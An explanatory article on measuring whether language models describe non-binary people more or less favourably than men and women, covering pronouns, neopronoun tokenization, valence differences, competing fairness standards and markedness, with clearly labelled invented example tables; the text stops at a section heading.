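# Measuring whether language models describe non-binary people more negatively or more positively than men and women

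## What the comparison measures

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of human writing to assign probabilities to words. They can also learn how that writing tends to describe people. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that if a model's training text repeats sentences beginning "The professor said that he", the model may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Researchers have measured such associations since the mid-2010s, and for gender they have mostly compared men with women. Fewer studies include non-binary people, whose gender is not exclusively man or woman, and test whether models describe them more negatively or more positively than men and women.

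The result of the comparison depends a good deal on which words the researcher uses for the group, which kind of model they test, and how they define "negatively".

### Non-binary people and the words for them

Gender here means gender identity, a person's own experience of their gender, as distinct from their body or how they dress. A non-binary person may identify partly as a man or a woman, as both, as neither, or as something else. The term also covers narrower identities such as genderqueer, genderfluid (not settled in a single gender) and agender (having no gender). Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, add that these terms are Western and English and do not accurately describe identities such as the Muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico.

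The terms "non-binary" and "transgender" overlap but are not interchangeable. A transgender person's gender differs from the one assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. Many transgender people are men or women. The Williams Institute, a research centre at the UCLA School of Law, published *New estimate* in August 2025, which reports that of the roughly 2.1 million transgender adults in the United States, 32.7% are trans women, 34.2% trans men and 33.1% non-binary. Not all non-binary people call themselves transgender. In an Italian interview study, *Non-Binary Clients' Experiences of Psychotherapy*, 13 of 25 non-binary participants did. The Williams Institute's *1.2 million LGBTQ adults in the US identify as nonbinary* reports that about 58% of non-binary LGBTQ adults in American surveys from 2016 to 2018 were cisgender and 42% transgender. That split depends on the definition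 in the institute's *Nonbinary LGBTQ Adults in the United States* (2021), which counted non-binary people as cisgender if they gave matching answers for sex at birth and current gender. The same report notes that activists sometimes count all non-binary people as transgender.

The binary genders, man and woman, include trans men and trans women, so comparing "transgender person" with "cisgender person" measures something different from comparing "non-binary person" with "man" and "woman". Researchers do not always distinguish the two comparisons. *The Price to Pay for Being Yourself*, a study of non-binary and genderqueer youth, criticizes research on "trans" people for often leaving unclear whether it means trans men and women or everyone the umbrella term covers.

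A language model's only input is text, so words have to convey a person's gender. The most direct are identity labels, which name the gender, such as "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "agender person". Titles can also indicate gender ("Mx." instead of "Mr." or "Ms."), as can the distinctive first names some non-binary people choose. Pronouns are the most frequent gender words in English, but they are much harder to interpret.

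Singular *they* is the best-known pronoun for non-binary people, but writers have also used it in place of *he* or *she* since the late 1300s, according to Renström (2025) in *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*. Its use for a specific non-binary person is recent. In "The applicant said they would be late", the reader can't tell whether the applicant is non-binary or the writer just doesn't know or care what gender the applicant is. Neopronouns, newer third-person pronouns such as *xe* and *ze*, avoid that ambiguity but are rare. In 2022 only about a quarter of American English speakers knew *ze* as a non-binary pronoun, and in one experiment that Renström describes, some readers took it for a misprint of *he*. Each neopronoun has a full set of forms (*xe, xem, xyr, xyrs, xemself*), and the sets are not fully standard. Dev and colleagues pair *ze* with *hir*, while *Gender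 Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025), which lists eight neopronoun sets, pairs it with *zir*.

Pronouns also don't correspond one-to-one with genders. Some non-binary people use *he* or *she*, some change pronouns between work and home, and some people who use *they* are not non-binary. In Dev and colleagues' survey of 19 non-binary people with some knowledge of AI, 84.2% used *they*, 26.3% *she*, 15.8% *he* and 5.3% (one person) *xe*, and nearly a third used more than one set. The sample was small and mostly white, so it can't represent non-binary people in general, but it does show that they don't all use the same pronouns. If a model continues sentences about "they" in more negative words than sentences about "she", that alone doesn't establish that it describes non-binary people more negatively.

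### How a model assigns probabilities to words

Two designs matter for these tests. An autoregressive model, such as GPT or Llama, predicts the next piece of text from what comes before it. Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one word from such a distribution, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and draws again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps:

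P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given".

A masked language model, such as BERT, fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the training with the sentence "The early bird catches the worm". The procedure hides "early" and "worm", then adjusts the model to make those words more probable in their gaps, given the words still visible. Repeating this over a huge amount of text produces a model that gives every word in its vocabulary a probability for any gap.

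The comparison a researcher can make depends on whether the model is masked or autoregressive. A masked model uses the words on both sides of a gap to fill it, so a researcher can write "The ___ is kind" and compare the probabilities of "man" and "woman" in the gap. An autoregressive model predicts each word only from the words before it, so the researcher either puts the gender first, as in "The non-binary person is", and measures the probability that the next word is "kind", or compares the probabilities of complete sentences.

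Masked models predict each hidden word separately, without regard to what fills the other gaps, as Xiao and Zhu note. This makes it harder to score a label such as "non-binary person", which takes up several gaps, than a single word such as "man". Rare words also have a low probability almost everywhere, whichever type of model is used. "Non-binary" may score far below "man" next to "kind" merely because people write it less often, so researchers usually measure how much the trait changes the word's probability rather than using the probability itself.

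Most people now use language models as chat assistants, which have been trained further after learning to predict text. A model without this further training, called a base model, continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this in two steps. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, annotators compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its predictions to adjust the chat model towards answers that people prefer. The training material can also include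 refusals, such as a polite "I can't fulfill that request" in response to questions about how to embezzle money.

A chat model's answer reflects both the text it learned from and its developers' and annotators' views of a good answer. If annotators mark down insulting generalisations, the finished model may decline to name the faults of non-binary people, or it may name none and add a sentence about respect. The base model could still give insulting words a higher probability after "non-binary person" than after "man". Both can be true because they concern different stages of training, but users read only the chat model's answers. A refusal contains no description of the person, so researchers can't treat it as a neutral description and have to decide separately how to handle it.

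### Four questions in one

Research on unfair language models usually distinguishes two kinds of harm. According to *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a system does allocational harm when it distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly among groups. It does representational harm when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

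Papers differ on how closely representational and allocational harm are connected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says only that representational harm is often upstream of allocational harm, and that it can do damage even where no loan or job is at stake. We think the second view is the better guide for measurement, because researchers who assume the connection have little reason to test it. Blodgett and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the 146 papers they read on "bias" in language technology, of which 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

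Representational harm also needs to be divided into kinds, and researchers divide it differently. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows a scheme that includes under-representation, denigration and stereotyping. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) separates seven kinds, including erasure, derogatory language and stereotyping. Four questions matter most for comparing non-binary people with men and women.

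A comparison of how language models write about non-binary people, men and women, or make decisions about them, can measure four things. The first is whether the group appears at all. A model that writes "both genders" leaves non-binary people out, even if it says nothing negative about them. The second is tone, meaning whether the words about the group are positive or negative. The third is whether the model gives everyone in the group the same fixed traits, whatever else the text reveals about them. The fourth is treatment, meaning whether a model that helps choose tenants, patients or job candidates decides differently when the person is non-binary. Treatment falls under allocational harm, and the other three fall under representational harm.

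Suppose a researcher writes a half-page biography of an invented person, Robin Hale, a 34-year-old librarian who wants to rent a flat. The biography has three versions, which differ only in whether Robin is a man, a woman or a non-binary person. For each version, a chat model summarises the biography, describes Robin's character and advises a landlord whether to accept Robin, doing each task 100 times. The figures below are also invented.

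| Question | What the researcher records | Man | Woman | Non-binary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Summaries that keep Robin's gender | 98 | 97 | 41 |
| Tone | Average score of the descriptions, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Fixed traits | Descriptions that call Robin "brave" or "creative" | 11 | 14 | 83 |
| Treatment | Recommendations to accept Robin as a tenant | 80 | 80 | 72 |

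The three measures support different conclusions, each correct for what it measures. A researcher who scored only the tone would report that the model favours non-binary people, one who counted only the summaries would report that it erases them, and one who looked only at the landlord's advice would report a modest disadvantage.

The non-binary Robin's high tone score comes largely from the model calling Robin brave or creative in 83 of 100 descriptions, although the biography gives no more reason to do so than the other versions do. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as negative generalisations, so these two compliments don't count under their definition. But it seems odd to say that nothing has gone wrong when the same compliments so often obscure the individual librarian. Measuring tone can't settle whether a flattering stereotype is harmful, because that is a question about values.

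The way a description mentions gender can also distort the other measurements. If some descriptions of the non-binary Robin mistakenly use "he", their tone scores partly measure how the model writes about a man.

### The sign of a difference

Valence is how positive or negative a word or a text is. Researchers get a number for it from human ratings, from word lists, or from classifiers that score sentiment (general tone), toxicity (offensiveness) or regard (respect for the person described). Once every score runs so that higher is more favourable, the valence difference is

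valence difference = score for non-binary people − score for men (or for women)

A positive result means the model described the non-binary person more favourably than the man or woman, and a negative result means less favourably. Robin's result is 0.55 − 0.30 = +0.25 compared with the man and 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 compared with the woman.

Toxicity scores need to be reversed before the comparison because a higher score is worse. If texts about non-binary people average 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and texts about men average 0.04, subtracting the men's average from the non-binary average gives +0.06, which looks like an advantage for non-binary people. Subtracting each score from 1 first gives 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06, which correctly shows a disadvantage.

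The comparison gives two valence differences, one between non-binary people and men and one between non-binary people and women. Averaging men and women together can hide both. If the scores are 0.20 for men, 0.60 for women and 0.40 for non-binary people, the difference from the average is zero, yet the model writes more favourably about non-binary people than about men (+0.20) and less favourably than about women (−0.20). A difference also doesn't show how positive or negative the descriptions are. If non-binary people score −0.50 and men score −0.60, the difference is +0.10, even though the model describes both groups negatively.

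Many fairness measures record the size of a difference between groups but not its direction. The general definition of group fairness in Gallegos and colleagues requires only that the absolute gap between groups stay below some threshold. The index that Shan and colleagues propose tests pronoun use, sentiment, toxicity, stereotypes and arithmetic separately, which keeps several of the four questions apart. But its sentiment part measures only how far scores spread around their average. The index uses eleven pronoun sets, but an example with three groups is easier to follow. Suppose men and women both score 0.20 and non-binary people score 0.50. The average is 0.30, the distances from it are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and their mean is about 0.13. If men and women instead score 0.40 and non-binary people score 0.10, the average and the distances are the same, so the index is too, although the valence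 difference has changed from +0.30 to −0.30.

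## Why include non-binary people, and which differences count as harm

Researchers can calculate a valence difference for non-binary people only if their study includes them, and most studies of gender bias have left them out. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. Of the 126 papers they gathered in 2020, 118 (93.6%) considered only men and women. In a second sample of 50 papers from 2020 and 2021, 41 (82%) did.

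In about a fifth of the first batch and a third of the second, the researchers acknowledged that gender isn't binary but used methods that treated it as binary. Their reasons were often practical. One team kept to two genders so that its results would fit existing datasets, and another couldn't find enough neopronouns in its texts. Devinney and colleagues had run into the same problem in their earlier work on news articles. Their category for people who were neither men nor women contained mostly mixed groups of men and women, so they had to look for other texts.

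Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from the previous ten years and found that 151 dealt with gender, so the gap doesn't reflect a lack of interest in gender.

### Why results for men and women don't carry over

Dev and colleagues argue that biases take a different form for non-binary people, so researchers can't work out how a model treats them from how it treats men and women. This is a reason to include non-binary people in studies. Part of the evidence comes from GloVe, an older program that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. The usual measure of closeness between lists, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

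In a version of GloVe trained on English Wikipedia, "doctor" had a similarity of 0.809 to "man" and 0.791 to "woman", while "nurse" had 0.616 and 0.746. "Nonbinary" had a similarity of only 0.037 to "doctor" and 0.129 to "nurse". The stereotype of the male doctor and female nurse hardly applies to non-binary people here, since the model barely associates them with either job. This is largely because words for non-binary people are rare in the training text. Wikipedia contained over 15 million uses of "he" but only about 4,500 of "xe", and most of those referred to an organisation called Xe.

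Dev and colleagues also found a difference in tone. They used the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two sets of words are to pleasant words such as "joy" and unpleasant ones such as "agony". A score of zero means no difference between the sets. Comparing words for binary and non-binary genders gave a score of 0.916, a large gap, and the non-binary words had the more negative associations. But the non-binary set also included "transgender" and "queer", which describe many men and women, so the gap can't be attributed to non-binary people alone.

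The same paper tested the masked model BERT on pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick." The model filled the gap with the matching pronoun 86% of the time for *he*, 79% for *she*, 52% for *they*, and never for *xe* or *ze*. The score for *they* may be lower partly because "they was" is wrong in standard English. The failure on neopronouns is harder to explain by grammar, and comparing *he* with *she* could not have revealed it. These results support including non-binary people as a separate group in tests, but GloVe and BERT are far simpler than today's chat models, so the results don't predict what such a test would find now.

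### What non-binary respondents worried about

Dev and colleagues also surveyed the 19 non-binary people whose pronouns appear in the previous section. The respondents were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media and mailing lists. Eight were researchers and six were software engineers. All but two were white, and most lived in the United States. They tried public demonstrations of three language tasks, described any harm they could foresee, and ranked the tasks by how severe that harm would be.

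The three tasks were named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text; coreference resolution, which identifies what words like "they" refer to; and machine translation. For each task, at least 16 of the 19 could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people.

Respondents most often ranked machine translation as the most harmful task. Eight ranked it highest for representational harm, against six for coreference resolution and four for named entity recognition. For allocational harm, the numbers were seven, four and six. Respondents pointed out that a system translating into English from a language with genderless pronouns has to choose a gender, and tends to do so by stereotype, so that a nurse becomes "she". It can also turn an accepted word into an insult, as when the Thai *kathoey* becomes "ladyboy". If a translation wrongly uses male terms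 in a hospital, staff might not ask a patient about pregnancy before prescribing a drug. Respondents also imagined someone being denied a visa because their evidence was mistranslated.

With so few people, a lead of one or two votes is weak evidence of which task is worst. The reasons respondents gave are more informative. They mostly feared that software would misgender non-binary people (refer to them as the wrong gender) or fail to recognise them as people at all. They worried less about unflattering descriptions, partly because none of the three tasks involves describing someone's character.

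### A list of harms drawn up with the people affected

Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) took a broader approach in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*. They began with existing research, trials of chat models, posts in an online trans community and a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then surveyed trans and non-binary people in the United States. The main text reports 120 respondents, while the appendix reports 110 who completed the first part and 104 who also completed the second. Finally, they held five online workshops with 20 trans and non-binary experts who had backgrounds in research, advocacy or support services. The participants in each workshop sorted harmful model behaviours into their own scheme, and the researchers merged the five schemes under headings from an earlier classification.

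The resulting taxonomy has five main categories. Representational harms account for more than half of the behaviours. The table gives an example from each category. Its last column is an inference from how tone scores work, not part of the taxonomy.

| Category | Example | Likely effect on a positive/negative score |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Presenting someone as an inspiration for living despite their gender | Score rises |
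| Interpersonal | Giving a character's former name, which they no longer use | Little or none |
| Quality of service | Explaining "transgender" in a way that makes no sense | Little or none |
| Social system | Treating the existence of trans and non-binary people as a two-sided debate | Little, if the wording is neutral |
| Allocative | Limiting someone's access to housing or healthcare | None, unless researchers follow the outcome |

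A tone score would pick up slurs and many other demeaning remarks, but it would miss much of the other harm, including refusals to discuss the subject and friendly but dangerous medical advice. Some harms show up only across many answers. One story about a thin non-binary character is harmless, but a model that almost never writes about fat non-binary characters excludes people.

A small trial in the same paper shows how an average score could mislead. Ungless and colleagues gave five models available in 2024 a total of 972 creative writing prompts, made by putting 27 phrases such as "agender person" and "cisgender man" into 36 templates. Gemini Pro, one of the five, also classified all the answers, including its own, and people checked about 2% of its labels. Four of the five models focused on negative experiences of gender more often for trans and non-binary characters than for cisgender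 ones. Two of those four, ChatGPT and OLMo, also wrote more "inspirational" content about trans and non-binary characters. If a sad story scores −0.5 and an inspiring one +0.5, their average is zero, the same as for two stories that don't dwell on gender.

The taxonomy covers trans men and women as well as non-binary people, and models don't always describe the two groups the same way. In a direct count of words such as "brave" and "inspiring", OLMo was about 1.75 times as likely to use them for transgender characters as for others, but showed no difference for non-binary characters. The taxonomy also doesn't show how often the harms happen. Only 13 of the 110 survey respondents said they'd had a bad experience with a language model on these topics, and 31 weren't sure.

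### Three standards for "biased"

Researchers often measure bias without defining it. Ghosh and Wilson found no working definition in 155 of the 189 papers they reviewed. They also argue that bias is different from harm, because a bias is a leaning that may or may not do damage. The field has three competing standards for calling a difference biased, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result.

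Under the equal-treatment standard, a model is biased if its output changes when only the gender in the text changes. For any text *x*, output *y* and pair of genders *g* and *g′*, an unbiased model would satisfy

P(y | x, g) = P(y | x, g′)

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for language models) and found that 32 relied on some version of this idea. The idea is appealing because researchers can check whether the answers match without knowing the right answer.

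Some differences in a model's output are correct. A model that calls one Robin "she" and another "they" has changed its output because of gender, as it should. Ignoring a real difference can be an error, as when a chat model described by Wang and colleagues wrongly stated that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. A model can also pass an equal-treatment test simply by ignoring gender. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. Having models identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results across four benchmarks and ten models.

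The baseline standard counts a model as biased if it departs from an external pattern, such as population statistics or the opinions of human raters. This allows for real differences between groups, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. If researchers use human opinion, a model that accurately reproduces people's prejudices counts as unbiased. Wang and colleagues warn that more than half of the benchmarks they examined leave open whether a model should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. One such test compares the jobs that a model gives to "the woman" and "the man". Good statistics on non-binary people are also scarce.

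The third standard is the judgement of the people affected. Ungless and colleagues take this approach and describe their goal as equity, not equality. They want a model to handle trans and non-binary topics in the most appropriate way, even if that differs from how it handles others. But the people affected don't all agree. The survey asked how often stories about trans and non-binary characters should mention discrimination, poverty or homelessness, compared with stories about other people. Of 104 respondents, 47 chose equal rates, 41 chose higher rates and 16 chose lower rates. The option for higher rates gave reflecting real experience as its example, so respondents were split mainly between equal treatment and a real-world baseline. Consulting the people affected is valuable, but researchers still have to choose between standards.

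### When the stereotype is flattering

In the invented example of Robin Hale, the librarian looking for a flat, the chat model called the non-binary Robin "brave" or "creative" far more often than the man or the woman. The model is biased by the equal-treatment standard, but that doesn't establish that anyone is worse off. The baseline standard is hard to apply because there are no statistics on how brave non-binary librarians are. If the researcher compares the model with human writers instead, the model passes if they give the same compliments just as often.

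The participants in Ungless and colleagues' workshops judged something very similar to be harmful. They called it "inspiration porn", a phrase from disability activism for treating people as inspiring merely because they have a disability. One expert felt unable to "show up authentically or be imperfect" because of the image others had formed. Another feared that people who didn't match the image would lose their place in the community.

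Similar evidence exists for other groups. *Marked Personas* (2023) found that when models described imagined people, they used "resilient" and "resilience" mainly for Black women and other women of colour. The paper cites research linking the "Strong Black Woman" stereotype to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. That research concerns society at large, and the stereotype has its own history, so the findings make harm to non-binary people plausible but don't demonstrate it.

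The perspective behind the praise may also matter. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) objects to models that portray a group as outsiders imagine it, because this continues a long practice of speaking on behalf of marginalised people. "Brave" fits that concern because it describes how a non-binary life looks to someone who finds it daunting, while the person living it may find it ordinary. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, one-dimensional portrayals especially harm groups that have long been portrayed that way.

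In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) criticises researchers for assuming that every association is harmful. For instance, linking women with motherhood is a stereotype but not necessarily an insult, and a single score can't distinguish stereotypes from insults. Some of Ungless and colleagues' participants wanted more cheerful stories and more attention to the community's strengths.

These positions differ less than they seem to. A story about a non-binary firefighter who is brave in a fire gives a reason for the word, whereas the librarian's biography gives none. The complaint is about praise that follows from the gender label alone and recurs whatever else the text contains. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In Ungless and colleagues' trial, the people who checked the classifications disagreed on whether a story counted if it was inspiring to read, or only if other characters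 drew inspiration from the non-binary one.

There are good reasons to treat flattering stereotypes as a probable harm, but the direct evidence is testimony. Neither Ungless and colleagues nor *Marked Personas* measured how such descriptions affect the non-binary people who read them. A researcher who finds that a model describes non-binary people more positively should at least check how often the same few traits recur and whether anything in the text explains them.

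### When a decision favours non-binary people

Now suppose the model advises the landlord to accept the non-binary Robin 84 times out of 100, and the man and the woman 80 times each. By the equal-treatment standard, the model is biased in favour of non-binary people by four percentage points. Tests of yes/no decisions have found small differences in this direction.

The baseline standard could support almost any verdict, depending on the baseline chosen. If real landlords accept only 70 of 100 such non-binary applicants, the model differs from them by 14 points, but matching them would mean copying their discrimination. If the baseline is how reliably tenants pay their rent, and gender makes no difference to that, nothing justifies the gap between 80 and 84. The people affected include the men and women who wanted the flat. Ungless and colleagues surveyed only trans and non-binary people,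 which suits a study of harm to that group but can't settle a dispute between groups.

The objection that this is unfair to men and women is therefore serious. When applicants compete for one flat, favouring one disadvantages the others. Descriptions are different, because a model can describe one person kindly without describing anyone else less kindly.

One reply, based on equity, is that if non-binary people face discrimination elsewhere, some preference for them may help to make up for it. Wang and colleagues treat such questions as normative, meaning that the answers depend on values, which researchers should state so that others can dispute them. They note that American federal law generally forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and sex but makes exceptions, including some to remedy past discrimination. The equity argument is a good defence of a deliberate policy, but a much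 weaker one of a model that says yes slightly more often when nobody chose the size of the preference or told the applicants about it. Researchers should report such a result as a difference in favour of non-binary people, not as "no bias", even though the direction is less expected.

Equal average acceptance rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. Devinney and colleagues suggest that for decisions such as hiring, measures of how individuals are treated may be more suitable than comparisons between groups. A model could accept 80% of men and 80% of non-binary people, yet reject some non-binary applicants it would have accepted as men, if it accepted equally many it would have rejected as men.

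### Objections to adding a third category

Some critics agree that research should include non-binary people but doubt that it should do so with one extra category. Dev and colleagues call it counterproductive to treat non-binary genders as a single third kind, and one of their respondents pointed out that "nonbinary" isn't one identity. An agender person and a genderfluid person may have little in common beyond not being exclusively a man or a woman.

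Researchers can test several identity labels and report each one separately, because the choice of label can change the results. In Ungless and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT responded to a prompt containing "demiman", a label for someone who is partly a man, with a character who was half human and half machine. Gemini Flash responded to "maverique", the name of another non-binary gender, with stories about mavericks. Averaging such answers with those for "non-binary person" would mix up how the model portrays a group with whether it interprets the word correctly. However, each separate label needs enough answers of its own, and the rarest labels may mainly test whether the model interprets them correctly. The umbrella term is also worth testing because many people use it for themselves, including 48 of the 110 respondents to Ungless and colleagues' survey.

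A deeper objection is that measuring people by category makes the categories seem more solid than they are. Dev and colleagues question whether language models should represent gender as separate units, since it can be fluid and change over a lifetime. Calado also criticizes the comparison itself. Setting "binary" against "non-binary" creates a new pair of opposites, and trying to make the scores equal assumes that the groups' positions in society are symmetrical, which they aren't. Equal scores could also mean that the model stereotypes everyone to the same degree.

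But language models respond to these words whether or not anyone measures it, and a study that avoids the categories can't detect that a model leaves non-binary people out. The objection to using the categories is stronger for software that guesses real people's gender from their names or photographs, because it forces them into a category someone else has chosen. A test that puts "non-binary person" into an invented biography doesn't guess anyone's gender. It measures a model's response to a label, and researchers can keep the categories from becoming fixed by describing their results as responses to that label, not as facts about non-binary people.

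## Choosing the words for each gender and the comparison group

A researcher can present the neighbour in "The neighbour fixed the fence" as non-binary by using an identity label ("the non-binary neighbour"), singular *they* ("the neighbour fixed their fence") or a neopronoun ("the neighbour fixed xyr fence"). Each choice also changes something besides gender. If the model then describes the neighbour less favourably than it describes a man, that other change may be the reason.

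### Singular *they*

*They* usually refers to several people. It can also refer to anyone who fits a description, as in "any expert worth their salt", or to one particular person. That person may be non-binary or of unknown gender, as with the applicant who "would be late". *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) counts both uses as one type.

Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups to sort uses of *they* in 174 Reddit comments into these three types. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of 48 of the human participants. The model did worst on *they* for one particular person. Recent models can therefore usually tell whether *they* is singular, but Hartmann didn't ask them to separate non-binary people from people of unknown gender.

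*Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) suggests that models handle singular *they* badly partly because plural *they* is much more common. Test sentences therefore need to make clear that *they* refers to one person. "Alex said they were tired" is better than "They were tired", but *they* could still refer to a group Alex belongs to. Adding "Alex uses they/them pronouns" removes most of the doubt. Because this sentence draws attention to Alex's pronouns, the version about a man needs "Alex uses he/him pronouns" as well.

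### Neopronouns

A neopronoun such as *xe* can't be plural, but it is rare, which affects how it is split into tokens, the whole words or pieces of words that a model reads. Many models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This turns common words into single tokens but leaves rare ones in pieces.

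*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) counted the tokens in each pronoun. *He*, *him* and *his* are one token each and *himself* is two, so the five grammatical forms (*his* counts twice) average 6/5 = 1.20 tokens. The paper's version of *xe* is split into *xe*, *x+em*, *x+ir*, *x+irs* and *x+ir+self*, an average of 10/5 = 2. Across nine neopronoun sets, the average was 1.87. The pieces of a split neopronoun also appear in unrelated words, so they give the model only weak evidence that the word is a pronoun.

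The effect was severe in Pythia, a family of small open models. After a sentence stating someone's pronouns, the models chose the right form of *he* 73% to 97% of the time, depending on model size, and the right form of *xe* less than 1% of the time. When the models could put a word such as "the" or "those" in front of the pronoun, they did so in 85% to 95% of cases with *xe* but in at most 24% with *he*, which means they treated *xe* as a noun. Ovalle and colleagues then gave each neopronoun form its own token and trained the models further. Accuracy reached 58.4% at best, compared with 14.1% after further training with the usual tokens. Splitting neopronouns into several tokens was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

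If such a model continues a sentence about "xe" with something garbled or unpleasant, it probably hasn't processed the word as a reference to a person. Researchers can correct a probability for the rarity of a word, but if the model has misread the sentence, no correction can make the continuation a measure of how it describes non-binary people.

### Identity labels and markedness

An identity label is the clearest way to state a gender, but labels differ in what they imply. "A man knocked at the door" only tells the reader who knocked. "A non-binary person knocked at the door" suggests that the visitor's gender matters to the story, because the writer could have left it out.

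Linguists call this difference markedness. The term first described grammar, where the English plural "dogs" is marked because it adds *-s* to the singular. *Marked Personas* explains that scholars later applied the idea to social categories, where people tend to mention membership of a group only when it departs from an assumed default. People say "wedding" and "same-sex wedding", but seldom "opposite-sex wedding". The default gender in English is "man", so "woman" is marked too, though it is a far more ordinary word than "non-binary".

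*Marked Personas* shows how strongly this can affect a description. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imagined people, giving only race and gender. The words that distinguished descriptions of men included "beard", "jeans" and "sports", while those for non-binary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations". *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports the same focus on gender identity. The non-binary descriptions in *Marked Personas* also contained more negations, such as "not", "neither" and "nor", possibly because the label contains "non-". A word list that counts negations as negative would then rate these descriptions as more negative because of the prefix. Testing "genderqueer" as well as "non-binary" helps check for this.

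Names indicate a group less conspicuously than explicit labels do. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) found that explicit labels, such as a person's religion, changed the jobs suggested by the early model GPT-2 more than first names from different continents did. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using names or an interview format reduced stereotyped descriptions of racial groups. Names are harder to use here because few reliably indicate that someone is non-binary.

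Very rare labels can fail altogether. ChatGPT, for example, described a "demiman" as half machine. Kirk and colleagues also tried "womxn", a spelling that some feminists use to include trans women and non-binary people. GPT-2 sometimes didn't treat it as a word for a person, and in one completion it wrote that the womxn "works as a battery".

### What to compare the non-binary neighbour with

Because of markedness, no single comparison is enough. Suppose a researcher uses a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) to score a model's completions of "The non-binary neighbour is ___" and several other sentences. The scores below are invented.

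| Subject of the sentence | Score | Non-binary score minus this score | What the difference can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | 0.40 | −0.30 | Stating a gender at all, and which gender it is |
| The male neighbour | 0.25 | −0.15 | Which gender it is, and how unusual the label is |
| The cisgender neighbour | 0.12 | −0.02 | Being non-binary, with a similarly specialised word on both sides |
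| The non-binary neighbour | 0.10 | – | – |

A researcher who used only "the neighbour" as the comparison would report a large disadvantage for non-binary people. Stating the other neighbour's gender halves this disadvantage, and calling that neighbour "cisgender", a word found mostly in discussions of gender identity, removes nearly all of it. In this example, the model seems to produce less favourable words around the vocabulary of gender identity, whichever group that vocabulary describes.

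That explains the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because people rarely call a man "cisgender" when they mention him, whereas a non-binary person who wants a text to reflect their gender often has to state it. The comparisons with a man and with a woman therefore answer the main question, and the other two help explain the answer. A full table would also have a row for the female neighbour.

Some evidence suggests that stating any identity changes what models write. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) compared completions about people with no stated identity, people with labels such as "cisgender" or "straight", and people with labels such as "nonbinary" or "gay". It scored differences in vocabulary from 0 (same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common). The two labelled groups differed from each other by 0.39, and each differed from the unlabelled group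 by about 0.60. But each model produced only 100 completions for the unlabelled group, against 1,000 and 2,000 for the others, and small samples tend to look more different on this measure. The study also didn't include plain phrases such as "male neighbour", so it can't separate the effect of stating a gender from the effect of using a specialised word.

The comparison terms also have problems. "Male neighbour" is slightly odd and may call to mind a police report. "Cisgender neighbour" doesn't specify whether the person is a man or a woman, and some surveys classify many non-binary people as cisgender. "Cisgender man" and "cisgender woman" are more exact. Sentence structure can also even out the emphasis on gender. "The neighbour is a man and ___" makes gender as explicit as "The neighbour is a non-binary person and ___" does.

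### What pooling hides

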